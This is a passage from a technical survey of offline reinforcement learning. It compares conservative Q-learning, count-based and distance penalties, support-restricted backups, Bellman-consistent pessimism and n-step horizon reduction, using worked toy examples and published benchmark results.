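The count-based penalty 1/√n is 0.01 for the better action. It values always playing that action at (0.8 − 0.01)/0.1 = 7.9 and chooses it. The table compares the resulting losses on both datasets:

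| Method | Loss with 2 lucky risky transitions | Loss with 10,000 better ones |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | 0 |
| CQL, α = 0.001 | 0.1 | 0 |
| CQL, α = 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| Penalty of 1/√n | 0 | 0 |

The CQL penalty for always playing the better action is 99α per step, because that action makes up 1% of the data. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the CQL penalty would still be 99α, while the count-based penalty would fall from 0.01 to 0.003. Kumar and colleagues point out that a smaller α is enough to cover the sampling error when there is more data, but someone has to lower α for the penalty to shrink.

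The greedy version with the log-sum-exp does slightly worse at α = 0.01. It ranks safe above the better action by 0.16, so it always chooses safe. Its true value is 5, less than the behaviour policy's. It switches to the better action once α falls below about 0.006.

The CQL penalty can also be too small when an action is common but the dataset is tiny. Suppose there are only two safe transitions and two risky ones, both with a reward of 1. Risky makes up half the data, so the penalty for always playing it is α. With α = 0.001, CQL learns a value of 9.99, while the count-based penalty gives 2.93, below the true value of 3. Both learners choose risky because the two actions have equal counts, but only the count-based learner predicts a poor return.

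Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that does use counts. Weighting the squared error by the size of the dataset changes the penalty to

α · [ν(a|s) − π_β(a|s)] / N(s,a)

As the data grow, the penalty shrinks faster than the sampling error, which falls only as 1/√N(s,a). α must therefore increase with the count to preserve the lower bound.

### The 2020 experiments

Most of the original experiments use D4RL, a benchmark of fixed datasets for simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On data from a single policy, CQL was usually close to the best earlier method. Its advantage was largest on data that mixed policies. When the data came from a random and an expert policy, CQL scored 91.1 on a two-legged walking robot, compared with 2.7 for the best competing method, and 110.5 on a hopping robot, compared with 11.1.

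CQL also did well on tasks that require combining parts of different recorded paths, scoring 61.2 in one medium-sized maze where every other method scored 0. But on one dataset for the robotic hand, simply imitating the recorded actions scored 56.9, while the better CQL version scored 40.3.

Kumar and colleagues also compared each method's predicted value for its policy with the return that policy achieved. The table gives predicted minus true value for three hopping-robot datasets. The ensemble's prediction is the minimum over 20 Q-networks, and BEAR, a 2019 method, restricts the policy to actions like those in the data.

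| Dataset | CQL(H) | CQL without the push-up | Ensemble of 20 | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-expert | −43 | −151 | +24,050 | +66 |
| hopper-mixed | −11 | −23 | +2,470 | +1,399 |
| hopper-medium | −7 | −157 | +885,000 | +4 |

Both CQL versions underestimated the policy's value on average, as the theory predicts for a suitable α, but these averages do not show whether the estimate was a lower bound at every state. The push-up reduced the underestimation, and it also improved the policy on two of the three datasets. On hopper-medium, the average return was 1,866 with the push-up and 1,028 without it.

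Another test compared the estimated values of random and recorded actions. On expert data for the hopping robot, BEAR increasingly assigned a higher value to the best of several random actions than to the recorded action, and its policy eventually deteriorated. CQL generally assigned the recorded action the higher value, and its policy did not deteriorate.

Performance depended heavily on α. On the robot tasks, the learner adjusted α automatically to keep the gap between the soft maximum and the recorded actions' average value near a threshold. In one medium-sized maze, this raised the success rate to 53%, from 21% with α fixed at 5. Training was also sensitive to the threshold. A threshold of 2 sometimes drove α into the millions and the Q-values down to about −1,000,000. On human demonstrations, a threshold of 10 sometimes let the Q-values rise above 1,000,000, so Kumar and colleagues used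 a threshold of 5 there.

For Atari games, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* sets the penalty weight α by hand, to 4 with 1% of the recorded data and to 1 with 10%. The smaller dataset needed a stronger penalty, and the penalty does not strengthen automatically when there is less data.

### What later evaluations found

The 20-network ensemble's errors were large partly because it had too few networks. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) also took the minimum prediction, but over many more networks. If the predictions are normally distributed, the minimum of 20 is about 1.9 standard deviations below their mean, and the minimum of 500 is about 3.0 below. Over 18 D4RL datasets, the larger ensembles averaged 84.5, compared with 73.7 for CQL, but the hopping robot needed 200 to 500 networks.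 A version that encourages the networks to disagree about unfamiliar actions averaged 85.2 and needed fewer than 50.

CQL's scores varied between implementations. On one mixed dataset for the hopping robot, An and colleagues obtained 86.3, compared with 48.6 in the original CQL paper. On human demonstrations of turning a pen, they obtained 35.2, compared with 55.8. The plain ensemble scored 9.5 on the pen dataset, which has only 5,000 transitions.

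The ranking also changed with the type of data. In *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) recorded new maze data in which the behaviour varied much more in some places than in others. CQL scored between 42 and 73 on four such datasets, while the improved ensemble scored 0 on all four.

CQL also had difficulty when the recorded actions varied more in some states than in others. In a small maze, the actions were consistent in narrow hallways but varied widely in open rooms, where most did not lead towards the goal. CQL imitated the unhelpful actions in the rooms too closely and got stuck. With a smaller α, it hit the hallway walls. Singh and colleagues trace this to using one α for every state, although the right amount of caution differs between states.

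The second dataset's problem appears in larger tasks too. Zhang and colleagues mixed random and expert data for two robots, with a million transitions in each mixture. CQL's performance fell as the random share rose from 50% to 90%. The 90% mixture still contained 100,000 expert transitions, so the expert's actions were rare only relative to the random ones. However, the number of expert transitions fell along with their share, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

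In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) varied α on a task in which a robot arm moves two cubes. The policy stayed closest to the recorded behaviour at α = 2, but its success rate was highest at α = 10. Raising α above 10 reduced success without keeping the policy any closer to the data. Lin and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty lowers the values of good and bad actions alike, leaving too little difference between them for the policy to choose well.

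## Trading bias against error: partial penalties and restricted backups

A stronger penalty makes a learner less likely to overestimate bad policies, but it also makes it underestimate good ones. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) expresses both effects in one inequality. Other methods limit the actions that a backup may use, penalise fewer actions, or apply pessimism only to the value of the starting state. Each has a setting that controls how cautious the learner is, and the dataset alone does not determine its best value.

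### One inequality for both kinds of error

Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π from the starting states and V̂(π) the learner's estimate. The learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest estimate. For any policy π, its loss is

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V(π)] + [V(π) − V̂(π)] + [V̂(π) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The third bracket is never positive, and the fourth is at most the largest overestimate of any policy. Therefore

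loss ≤ min over π of {[V(π*) − V(π)] + [V(π) − V̂(π)]} + max over π of [V̂(π) − V(π)]

The first term is small if there is at least one good policy that the learner does not underestimate by much. The second is small only if the learner does not overestimate any policy by much, which is far harder to ensure. In the safe/risky problem without a penalty, the first term is minimized by the policy that always plays risky, which gives (5 − 3) + (3 − 10) = −5. The largest overestimate is 7, so the bound is −5 + 7 = 2, which equals the loss.

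Buckman and colleagues argue that a plain learner will usually perform close to its worst case on real tasks. Bad policies far outnumber good ones, and the dataset contains little information about most of them, so some bad policy is likely to look best.

### A partial penalty

Suppose that, with high probability, the unpenalised estimate of every policy π is within u(π) of its true value. If the learner subtracts λ·u(π), with a weight λ between 0 and 1, it underestimates π by at most (1+λ)·u(π) and overestimates it by at most (1−λ)·u(π). The inequality then becomes

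loss ≤ min over π of {[V(π*) − V(π)] + (1+λ)·u(π)} + (1−λ) · max over π of u(π)

With the count penalty 1/√n, u is 0.1 for always playing safe and 7.07 for always playing risky. As λ increases, the learner switches from risky to safe at λ = 0.72, where the penalised rewards, 1 − 0.707λ for risky and 0.5 − 0.01λ for safe, are equal.

| λ | Bound on the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.17 | 2 |
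| 0.5 | 3.69 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.94 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

Buckman and colleagues say that the best weight is generally between 0 and 1. This can be true of the actual loss, but the bound is never smaller at a partial weight than at λ = 1, because raising λ increases the first term in proportion to one policy's uncertainty and reduces the second in proportion to the largest uncertainty of any policy.

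A partial penalty can help when the data contain 10,000 risky transitions with an average reward of 0.3 but too few safe ones for the learner to choose correctly under the full penalty. With 9 safe transitions, the learner chooses the safe action if the penalty weight λ is below 0.62. The dataset with two lucky risky rewards requires λ above 0.72, so no single weight gives the right policy on both datasets.

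### Penalising uncertainty or distance

Many methods for neural networks penalise a policy for differing from the behaviour policy. Buckman and colleagues call such methods proximal and study the penalty

λ · TV(s) / (1−γ)², where TV(s) = ½ · Σ |π(a|s) − π_β(a|s)|

TV(s) is the total variation distance, the share of probability that π moves from some actions to others at state s.

This penalty is the uncertainty penalty under the assumption that every action has the largest possible error, 1/(1−γ), no matter how often it occurs in the data. An uncertainty penalty that uses the counts can therefore always be at least as tight as this one.

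Like the CQL penalty, the distance penalty does not shrink as data accumulate. In the earlier dataset, 1% of a million transitions use an action with a reward of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for safe. Moving all probability to the better action gains 0.3 per step and adds 100λ to the penalty for each unit of probability moved. If λ exceeds 0.003, the learner copies the data and earns 5.03 instead of 8 at γ = 0.9. In the dataset with two lucky rewards, the apparent gain from risky is 0.5, so λ must exceed 0.005 to prevent the wrong choice. The count penalty gives the right policy on both datasets for any λ from 0.72 to 1.

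A weight of 1−γ or more always produces pure imitation. Moving one unit of probability can raise a state's value by at most 1/(1−γ), and at this weight the penalty for moving it is at least as large.

Buckman and colleagues tested these predictions in a grid of 64 cells with random rewards, where moves went in a random direction 20% of the time. One experiment used 2,000 transitions and varied the behaviour policy from random to optimal. Another used up to 200,000 transitions from a policy that acted optimally half the time and randomly otherwise. The learner with the uncertainty penalty performed best and approached the optimum as the data grew. The learner with the distance penalty did somewhat better than imitation but did not approach the optimum. The plain learner did poorly when the data came from a nearly deterministic policy, because such data leave out most actions.

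They also trained neural networks on 500,000 transitions from each of four MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games. The pessimistic learner matched imitation on near-optimal data and did somewhat better than imitation on more varied data. But in Freeway it barely beat imitation, while the plain learner was nearly optimal on some data mixtures. These experiments used only the distance penalty, so the evidence that uncertainty penalties work better comes from the small grid. Buckman and colleagues thought that only distance penalties then had a theoretical basis for neural networks, because nobody knew how to compute a better valid uncertainty for a network.

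### Restricting the backup

A learner can also leave doubtful actions out of the backup altogether. BEAR, the 2019 method by Kumar and colleagues, takes the maximum only over a set of allowed policies Π:

(T^Π Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) · max over π in Π of Σ π(a′|s′) · Q(s′,a′)

Like the unrestricted operator, it is a contraction.

Two constants describe the effect of Π. The coverage term C(Π) is a discounted average of density ratios, like the one for all policies, but it includes only the states that sequences of policies in Π can reach. It grows as Π grows. The suboptimality constant, written B(Π) here, is the largest amount by which restricting one backup to Π can lower the optimal value of a state. It shrinks as Π grows and is zero if Π contains an optimal policy. After many rounds, the bound is

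2γ/(1−γ)² · C(Π) · δ(Π) + B(Π)/(1−γ)

where δ(Π) is the largest expected regression error under any allowed policy at each state, averaged over the states in the data.

The paper states this theorem for two different quantities. The main text bounds the difference between the final policy's true value and the optimal value. The appendix bounds the difference between the learned value V_k and the optimal value, which is the version the proof covers. Both statements leave out the factor of 2 that appears in the proof.

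The two quantities can differ. Without any restriction, the learned value in the safe/risky problem is off by 5, but the policy loses only 2. A bound on the policy's loss should still follow once the factor of 2 is restored, because the proof cites earlier results for its first term, and those results bound a policy's loss.

### The support threshold

Kumar and colleagues propose letting Π contain every policy that uses only actions whose probability under the behaviour policy is at least some threshold τ. If the behaviour policy is nearly uniform, a constraint on distance from it would force the learner to act almost at random, whereas a support threshold lets the learner always choose the best action.

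The two example datasets show what the threshold does. Since there is only one state, C(Π) is 1.

| Dataset | Threshold τ | Error term | Bias term | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lucky risky rewards | None | 126 | 0 | 2 |
| Two lucky risky rewards | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% better action | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% better action | 0.02 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, the threshold excludes risky, which makes up only 0.02% of the data. In the last row, it excludes the better action. One restricted backup then gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7 instead of 8, so B(Π) is 0.3 and the bias term is 0.3/0.1 = 3.

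Like the CQL penalty, the threshold depends on frequencies, not counts. A threshold of 0.001 admits an action that makes up 1% of the data, whether that action has 10,000 records or 2.

With many states, the threshold also affects coverage. A second theorem gives

C(Π) ≤ C(π_β) · [1 + γ(1−τ) / ((1−γ)·f(τ))]

where C(π_β) is the coefficient for the behaviour policy alone and f(τ) is the smallest share of the data at any state that the allowed actions can reach. At γ = 0.9, with τ = 0.1 and f(τ) = 0.01, the bracket is 811. If raising τ to 0.2 cuts off the rarest states, so that f(τ) becomes 0.1, the bracket falls to 73.

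BEAR limits the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of sampled actions, instead of applying τ directly, because the behaviour policy is unknown. In simulations with simple one-dimensional distributions, this distance barely distinguished between distributions with the same range when computed from few samples. It is therefore a rough test of whether the policy stays within the range of recorded actions, but no theorem links its limit to a particular τ.

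Kumar and colleagues trained BEAR on a million transitions each from random, mediocre and near-optimal policies for simulated robots. On mediocre data, it clearly beat both a standard algorithm and an earlier method that stays closer to the recorded behaviour. It was the only one of these methods that learned well from both random and near-optimal data. The standard algorithm often did well on random data, where few actions are out of distribution. Replacing the discrepancy with a KL divergence, which compares action frequencies more strictly, gave worse results on mediocre data even after extensive tuning. BEAR's performance still sometimes fell during long training runs.

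*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) adjusts the next action instead of defining an allowed set. The method starts from the learned policy's action and takes a small step in the direction that increases a lower confidence bound on the Q-value. This bound is the average of two Q-networks' estimates minus half the difference between them. Over 17 benchmark tasks, the method raised the total score of one existing algorithm from 851 to 1,254 and that of a stronger one from 1,339 to 1,429.

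Their convergence proof has a gap. It assumes that any two Q-functions differ less at the new action than at the original one, because the new action has lower uncertainty. But the uncertainty measures the disagreement between two trained networks, which does not limit how much two arbitrary Q-functions can differ.

### Weakening the CQL penalty

CQL lowers the value of any action that the learner favours more than the behaviour policy does, even if that value can be estimated accurately from the data. Several later methods penalise fewer actions.

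*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (Shimizu, Levine and colleagues, 2024) describes mildly conservative Q-learning, a 2022 method, as lowering values only for out-of-distribution actions. The paper's own method, SCQ, goes further and penalises an action only if it is far from every action recorded at that state. Neural networks tend to interpolate well but extrapolate badly, so SCQ leaves the values of actions near the data alone. Its objective adds α times the average value of the distant actions to the usual regression loss, and has no term that raises the values of recorded actions.

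The guarantee weakens to a lower bound with some slack. Shimizu and colleagues assume that the learned values of actions near the data are within ε of the truth, and show that for a suitable α, no learned value then exceeds the true value by more than ε. They also prove that for any CQL penalty weight, some α puts SCQ's estimate of the learned policy's value at each state between CQL's estimate and the true value.

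The assumption covers the kind of error that arises in the safe/risky problem. SCQ guards against errors from extrapolating to new actions, but not against errors from a few misleading records. The dataset contains the risky action, so SCQ does not penalise it. If the policy always plays risky, the assumption holds only with ε = 7, which allows the overestimate that the penalty should prevent.

The proofs cover only problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and they leave out the sampling error of the backup. They also assume that fitting the penalty never raises a value, which may not hold when features are shared. For example, if a single weight w gives two actions the values w and −w, lowering the first value raises the second.

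In practice, SCQ trains a network to reconstruct recorded actions and treats an action as distant if its reconstruction error is above the average for the data. SCQ almost always misclassifies some recorded actions as distant, because their errors exceed that average too. Shimizu and colleagues say this misclassification is why performance falls when α is too large.

| Average score | CQL | Mildly conservative Q-learning | SCQ |
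|---|---|---|---|
| 15 robot locomotion datasets | 70.4 | 70.0 | 80.3 |
| 6 maze datasets | 50.6 | Not reported | 79.2 |

Shimizu and colleagues could not reproduce the published scores of mildly conservative Q-learning, so the table gives the scores from their own rerun. When they ran the method on the mazes, it scored zero on most of them.

The milder penalty explains only part of SCQ's advantage in the mazes. Without the penalty (α = 0), SCQ still scored 61.6 and 62.6 in the two large mazes, while CQL scored about 15 in each. In most mazes, SCQ also uses a separate term to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and this term may account for much of the difference. The penalty mattered far more on one mixed dataset for a running robot, where SCQ scored 98.8 with it and 13.4 without it.

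### Correcting the target instead of penalising the policy

Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the regression target. For a policy that chooses one action π(s) at each state, the target for a recorded action a is

(T̂^πQ)(s,a) − κγ · [(T̂^πQ)(s,a) − Q(s,π(s))] − γω · (π(s) − a)²

The middle term pulls the backup towards the current value of the policy's own action. The last term lowers the target when the recorded action differs from the policy's action, and is zero when a = π(s). Unlike CQL, the method therefore does not directly penalize the policy's own action.

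When κ and γ are below 1, the operator is still a contraction, but its factor rises from γ to γ + κγ(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.3, reducing the error tenfold takes up to 326 backups instead of 229.

The guarantee bounds the error in both directions, so the learned values may be too high. The learned value of the policy equals its true value when there is no sampling error, and otherwise differs from it by at most order 1/((1−γ)²√n). For a policy that always takes the risky action, both extra terms are zero at the fixed point and the learned value is 10, the same as with no correction.

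The bound for individual Q-values requires κ < (1−γ)/(γ+γ²), a limit of about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. On five datasets, Chen and Chen use values of 0.1 to 0.3, about 20 to 60 times that limit. They set κ to zero on the other ten, which removes the middle term.

They compared their method with eleven others on 15 robot datasets, rescaling the scores on each dataset so that the best method received 1 and the worst 0. Their method averaged 0.96, the next best 0.82, and CQL 0.69, though this rescaling can make small differences look large. In tests on two datasets, performance fell when ω was 2 or more, which fits the view that too much conservatism is harmful.

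### One pessimistic value for each policy

A penalty at every state-action pair can make the learner more pessimistic than necessary, because it must allow for errors that no single plausible value function would make together. Xie, Cheng and colleagues, in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism only to the value of the starting state. For each policy π:

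1. Keep every function f in the class F whose estimated Bellman error on the data is at most a tolerance.
2. Among these functions, find the lowest value that any of them gives π at the starting state.

The learner then chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest. To remove the variance of random transitions from the estimated Bellman error, it subtracts the smallest squared error that any function in F achieves on the same targets.

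In the safe/risky problem, suppose F contains all tables and the tolerance is one divided by the number of transitions. A value x for always playing risky implies an average reward of 0.1x, and the data give an average of 1. Since only 2 of the 10,002 transitions are risky, x is acceptable if

(2/10,002) · (0.1x − 1)² ≤ 1/10,002

The lowest acceptable value is 2.93, compared with 4.9 for always playing safe, so the learner chooses safe. The count penalty 1/√n gives the same values.

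If the tolerance is large enough to keep the true function Q^π for every policy π, no policy's lowest value exceeds its true value. As in the earlier argument for whole policies, the loss compared with any policy π is then at most V(π) minus π's lowest value. This gap is no larger than the difference between the highest and lowest starting values for π among the remaining functions. These functions have small Bellman errors on the data, so the difference is small if the errors are also small on the states and actions that π visits.

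Let C be the largest ratio between a function's mean squared Bellman error under π and under the data. With n transitions and a set Π of candidate policies, the loss compared with π is at most a constant times

V_max/(1−γ) · √(C · log(|F||Π|/δ)/n) + √(C · ε_F)/(1−γ)

where ε_F here combines the errors from failures of realizability and completeness. The data only need to cover the policy used for comparison. If this is the behaviour policy, C is 1, so the learner is guaranteed not to do much worse than the recorded behaviour when n is large and ε_F is small.

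The guarantee requires F to be nearly complete, as ordinary fitted Q-iteration does. Penalised backups require more of F, because a class that contains every exact backup may not contain those backups minus a penalty. For problems with d linear features and few actions, Xie and colleagues reduce the data requirement of Jin and colleagues' penalty by a factor of about d.

The bound also adapts to partial coverage. One can split a policy's visits into a part that the data cover well and a second part, where the loss depends on how much the remaining functions disagree. Putting more visits in the first part makes C larger but leaves fewer in the second. BEAR's user has to choose such a balance in advance by setting τ. With this bound, the split occurs only in the proof, so the guarantee holds for the best split without the user having to choose it.

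This method is too slow to use directly because it evaluates every policy separately. With 100 states and two actions, there are about 10³⁰ policies that choose one action per state. Xie and colleagues therefore propose a practical version that alternates two steps. The first finds the function that minimizes the sum of its starting value and a multiple of its Bellman error. The second gradually shifts the policy towards actions with high values under that function.

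The practical version has a weaker guarantee. Its loss falls as n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as much data instead of 4 times. With linear functions, the rate improves to n^(−1/3), and halving the loss takes 8 times as much data. Xie and colleagues left benchmark tests to future work.

### Choosing the weight without the environment

The usual way to set a penalty weight is to train with several values, run each resulting policy and keep the best. Buckman and colleagues point out that offline learning rules this out, because running a policy collects new information from the environment. Published scores often depend on settings that an offline user would have no direct way to find:

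| Method | Setting | Values in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty and distance penalties (Buckman and colleagues) | λ, including constants | 1 in the grid, 0.25 in MinAtar |
| BEAR (Kumar and colleagues) | Limit on the discrepancy | 0.05 |
| SCQ (Shimizu and colleagues) | α | 0.05 to 15, set for each dataset |
| Corrected target (Chen and Chen) | κ and ω | 0 to 0.3 and 0 to 2.5, set for each dataset |
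| Pessimistic auxiliary policy (Zhang and colleagues) | Weight of the uncertainty | 1 |

A fixed value across tasks is easier to reuse, but it comes from experience with similar benchmarks. Shimizu and colleagues name the extensive tuning as one of SCQ's two main drawbacks. They suggest adjusting α automatically, as CQL can, but that method needs a target for the gap between values. CQL's results were sensitive to this target, so automatic adjustment replaces the choice of α with the choice of a target.

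The penalty weight can instead be set by choosing a confidence level. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a penalty of √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) at confidence 1−δ. This is 1/√n at 73% confidence, 1.36/√n at 95% and 1.63/√n at 99%. When the data contain 10,000 risky transitions averaging 0.3, the learner needs 23 safe transitions averaging 0.5 to choose the safe action at 73% confidence, 41 at 95% and 57 at 99%. The user still has to decide how much protection is worth the extra data.

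The constants in general theorems are often too large for this approach. At γ = 0.9, the tolerance in Xie and colleagues' theorem is more than 13,900 times the one used in the example above. It would allow a value of zero for both policies, so the learner could not choose between them. The tolerance also depends on how well F approximates the true value functions, which the user does not know. Xie and colleagues suggest model selection as a solution but do not develop it.

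Holding out part of the data to compare policies can fail in the same way as Double Q-learning, because both parts may contain a lucky transition. Comparing policies learned with different penalty weights λ by a valid lower bound on their values always selects the full penalty, because the policy learned at λ = 1 has the highest lower bound by definition.

Buckman and colleagues also consider a weight that decreases as the dataset grows. They argue that a principled rule for decreasing it would have to come from an estimate of uncertainty, which the learner could instead use directly as the penalty.

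Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty would not determine the right λ. The same two rewards of 1 can come from a risky action that gives that reward 30% of the time or from one that always does. To choose correctly, λ must be above 0.72 in the first case and below it in the second, so no rule based only on the dataset can be right in both. Choosing risky loses 2 in the first case, and choosing safe loses 5 in the second. The probability of seeing two rewards of 1 is 0.09 in the first case and 1 in the second. If these are the only possibilities, choosing risky has the lower expected loss whenever the prior probability of the second case exceeds about 3.5%.

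## Using fewer backups to shorten the sum

One-step backups carry a reward back along a path one state at a time, and every backup can add an error. A learner that backs up over n recorded steps at once needs only one backup for every n steps, so errors that arise once per backup, such as regression errors, build up less. Backing up over n steps also changes what the learner estimates, because the behaviour policy chose the recorded actions.

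### The n-step backup

Suppose the dataset contains whole trajectories. From a recorded pair (s₀,a₀), the learner can then follow the next n transitions to a state sₙ and use the target

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1) · r_{n−1} + γ^n · max over a′ of Q(sₙ,a′)

This target is called uncorrected, because it uses the recorded rewards even where the learner's own policy would have acted differently.

The contraction proof for one-step backups also works for n-step backups with γ^n in place of γ, because the target weights the value at sₙ by γ^n. If each backup adds an error of at most ε, the distance to the operator's exact fixed point stays below ε/(1−γ^n), apart from what remains of the starting error. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier on ε falls from 100 for one-step backups to about 20 for n = 5, 10.5 for n = 10 and 2.5 for n = 50.

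The total error shrinks only if ε does not grow along with n. Longer backups help with regression error because it occurs once per backup, however many rewards the target contains, but an error in the rewards occurs at every step. Suppose a learner evaluates the policy of always playing risky using stretches of ten risky actions, all with a reward of 1. Each backup then overstates the return by 4.56, as much as ten one-step backups would. The multiplier 1/(1−0.9¹⁰) is 1.54, so the total error is 7, the same as with one-step backups.

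Longer targets are also noisier. If rewards vary independently and γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of ten rewards has about three times the standard deviation of a single reward.

### Where the fixed point moves

An uncorrected target follows the behaviour policy for the n−1 steps after the first action. In the safe/risky problem with n = 10, those nine actions are almost certainly safe. The learned values are 5.27 for safe and 5.77 for risky, compared with 9.5 and 10 for one-step backups. The overestimates fall from 4.5 and 5.2 to 0.27 and 0.97, but the policy does not improve. Both actions have the same continuation, so risky still looks better by 0.5, and the learner still loses 2.

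Using fewer backups can also make a correct policy wrong. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Action B gives no reward but leads to a state with two actions that each end the task, one with a reward of 10 and the other with none. The behaviour policy chooses the rewarding one 5% of the time. At γ = 0.9, a one-step backup values B at 0.9 × 10 = 9. A two-step target averages 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so the learner chooses A and gets 8 less than it could have, even with more data from the same behaviour policy.

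The bias disappears if the recorded actions after the first are optimal. So n-step methods suit data in which short stretches of behaviour are nearly optimal, even if whole trajectories are not.

### Experiments with up to a billion transitions

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether long horizons prevent offline learning from improving with more data. They used four simulated robot tasks: moving eight cubes, steering a humanoid through a giant maze, and solving two puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons. For each task they generated datasets of 1 million to 1 billion transitions from scripted policies that moved about, stacked cubes or pressed buttons at random. The scripts had no information about the goals that the learner had to reach.

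To isolate the effect of the horizon, they made the tasks easier in other ways. The learner received exact positions instead of images, and they removed goals that might require generalising beyond the data. Standard methods learned well from data the same scripts produced with two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the data covered the necessary behaviour.

None of the four standard methods solved all the full-size tasks, and none ever completed the eight-cube task. One method, SAC+BC, learns values with one-step backups and keeps its policy close to the recorded actions. On the 20-button puzzle, its average success rate was 17% with 1 million transitions and 16% with 1 billion. It usually solved the first of five test goals and never solved the others. Networks of up to 591 million parameters helped on some tasks but were not enough to master them. Larger ensembles, other architectures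 and longer training did not help consistently.

Park and colleagues measured the accumulation of errors directly in a simpler experiment. In a "combination lock", the agent must choose the correct one of two actions in each of H states, and any mistake sends it back to the start. They trained one Q-network with one-step backups and another with 64-step backups, for values of H from 256 to 4,096. With H = 4,096, a value must pass through about 4,096 one-step backups to get from the goal to the start, but only 64 of the longer ones.

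Both networks fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step network's values were much further from the true ones. Its errors grew with distance from the goal, and its success rate fell faster as H increased. A larger network or a lower learning rate gave little or no improvement. The geometric sum predicts this pattern when small regression errors pass from one backup to the next. The 64-step data consisted of runs of 64 correct or 64 incorrect actions, so a correct first action was always followed by optimal ones. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of longer backups in a setting that avoids their main drawback.

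On the robot tasks, Park and colleagues compared SAC+BC with a version that used 25-step targets for the puzzles and 50-step targets for the other tasks. At their discount factor of 0.999, this reduces the error multiplier from 1,000 to about 40 for the puzzles and 20 for the other tasks. They also tested two methods that split the policy into two levels. In hierarchical cloning, a high-level policy imitates the data to propose a subgoal n steps ahead, and a low-level policy imitates the actions that lead there. Their own method, SHARSA, draws 32 proposed subgoals and picks the one with the highest value. It learns those values with n-step backups that evaluate the recorded behaviour, so no backup takes a maximum over doubtful actions.

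| Task and number of transitions | SAC+BC | n-step SAC+BC | Hierarchical cloning | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-button puzzle, 1 billion | 16% | 71% | 5% | 96% |
| 24-button puzzle, 1 billion | 16% | 36% | 4% | 71% |
| Eight cubes, 1 billion | 0% | 0% | 27% | 21% |
| Humanoid maze, 100 million | 36% | 91% | 27% | 53% |

The puzzle and maze results support the view that one-step value learning limited performance. The cube results do not support it, because longer backups alone achieved nothing and imitation with subgoals did slightly better than SHARSA. Park and colleagues attribute such cases to a separate difficulty: even with perfect values, a single policy may struggle to represent the best action for every distant goal.

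Longer backups also helped only with enough data. On the 20-button puzzle with 1 million transitions, the n-step version scored 0% and the one-step version scored 17%. With 10 million, the n-step version scored 40% and the one-step version 19%. More data did not always help, though. SHARSA's success rate with the cubes fell from 36% at 100 million transitions to 21% at 1 billion.

The robot comparison varies more than the number of backups. An n-step target also pulls the values towards those of the behaviour policy, and Park and colleagues tuned the strength of imitation separately for each version. The combination lock isolates the mechanism better, but the robot tasks are better evidence that it matters in practice.

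### What a short segment can leave out

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their n-step methods assume nearly optimal behaviour within short segments. In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) argue that shortening the horizon can discard information that no algorithm can recover, even with unlimited data.

In one of their constructions, the agent makes a series of decisions, and at each one it can be greedy for a reward of 1 or patient for a reward of 0. If it has ever been greedy, it receives a large penalty at the end. With ten decisions and a penalty of 100, always being greedy gives 10 − 100 = −90, while always being patient gives 0. A learner that adds up only the ten rewards before the penalty gets 10 for greedy and 0 for patient, so it chooses the worse policy. Raising the penalty increases the loss but doesn't change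 the learner's totals.

In two further constructions, the training segments begin after the only decision that matters, so they look the same whichever action the agent took. To rule out such cases, Nidadala and Guthi call a problem H-sufficient if every policy whose observable segments of length H have the same distribution as the optimal policy's also has the same full return as the optimal policy.

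They name n-step targets, sequence models trained on fixed windows and hierarchical methods as examples of horizon reduction. However, their impossibility results cover only learners that depend solely on the segments. An n-step target ends with the value Q(sₙ,a′), which can carry the penalty back from later steps, provided that the state records whether the agent has been greedy. SHARSA's value function also includes such a term. The results apply to learners that maximise truncated returns and to sequence models that use only the data inside their windows.

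Uncorrected n-step targets can still fail in the greedy/patient problem, even though the data contain the necessary information, because the targets include rewards from the behaviour policy's later actions instead of the learned policy's. Suppose the behaviour policy is greedy 90% of the time and the learner uses five-step targets without discounting. After a patient first action, the next four recorded actions almost always include a greedy one, so the penalty seems unavoidable. The learner then values greedy above patient by 1 at the start and ends up with a return of −90. One-step backups correctly value patient above greedy by 90.

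### Combining longer backups with a conservative penalty

Peng's Q(λ) is an older method that averages targets of every length, giving the n-step target a weight of (1−λ)λ^(n−1). The average length is 1/(1−λ) steps, and with λ = 0 the method uses only one-step targets. In *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning*, Kozuno, Tang and colleagues (2021) proved that the method reaches an optimal policy if the behaviour policy slowly follows the greedy one. A fixed dataset cannot meet this condition, because its behaviour policy never changes.

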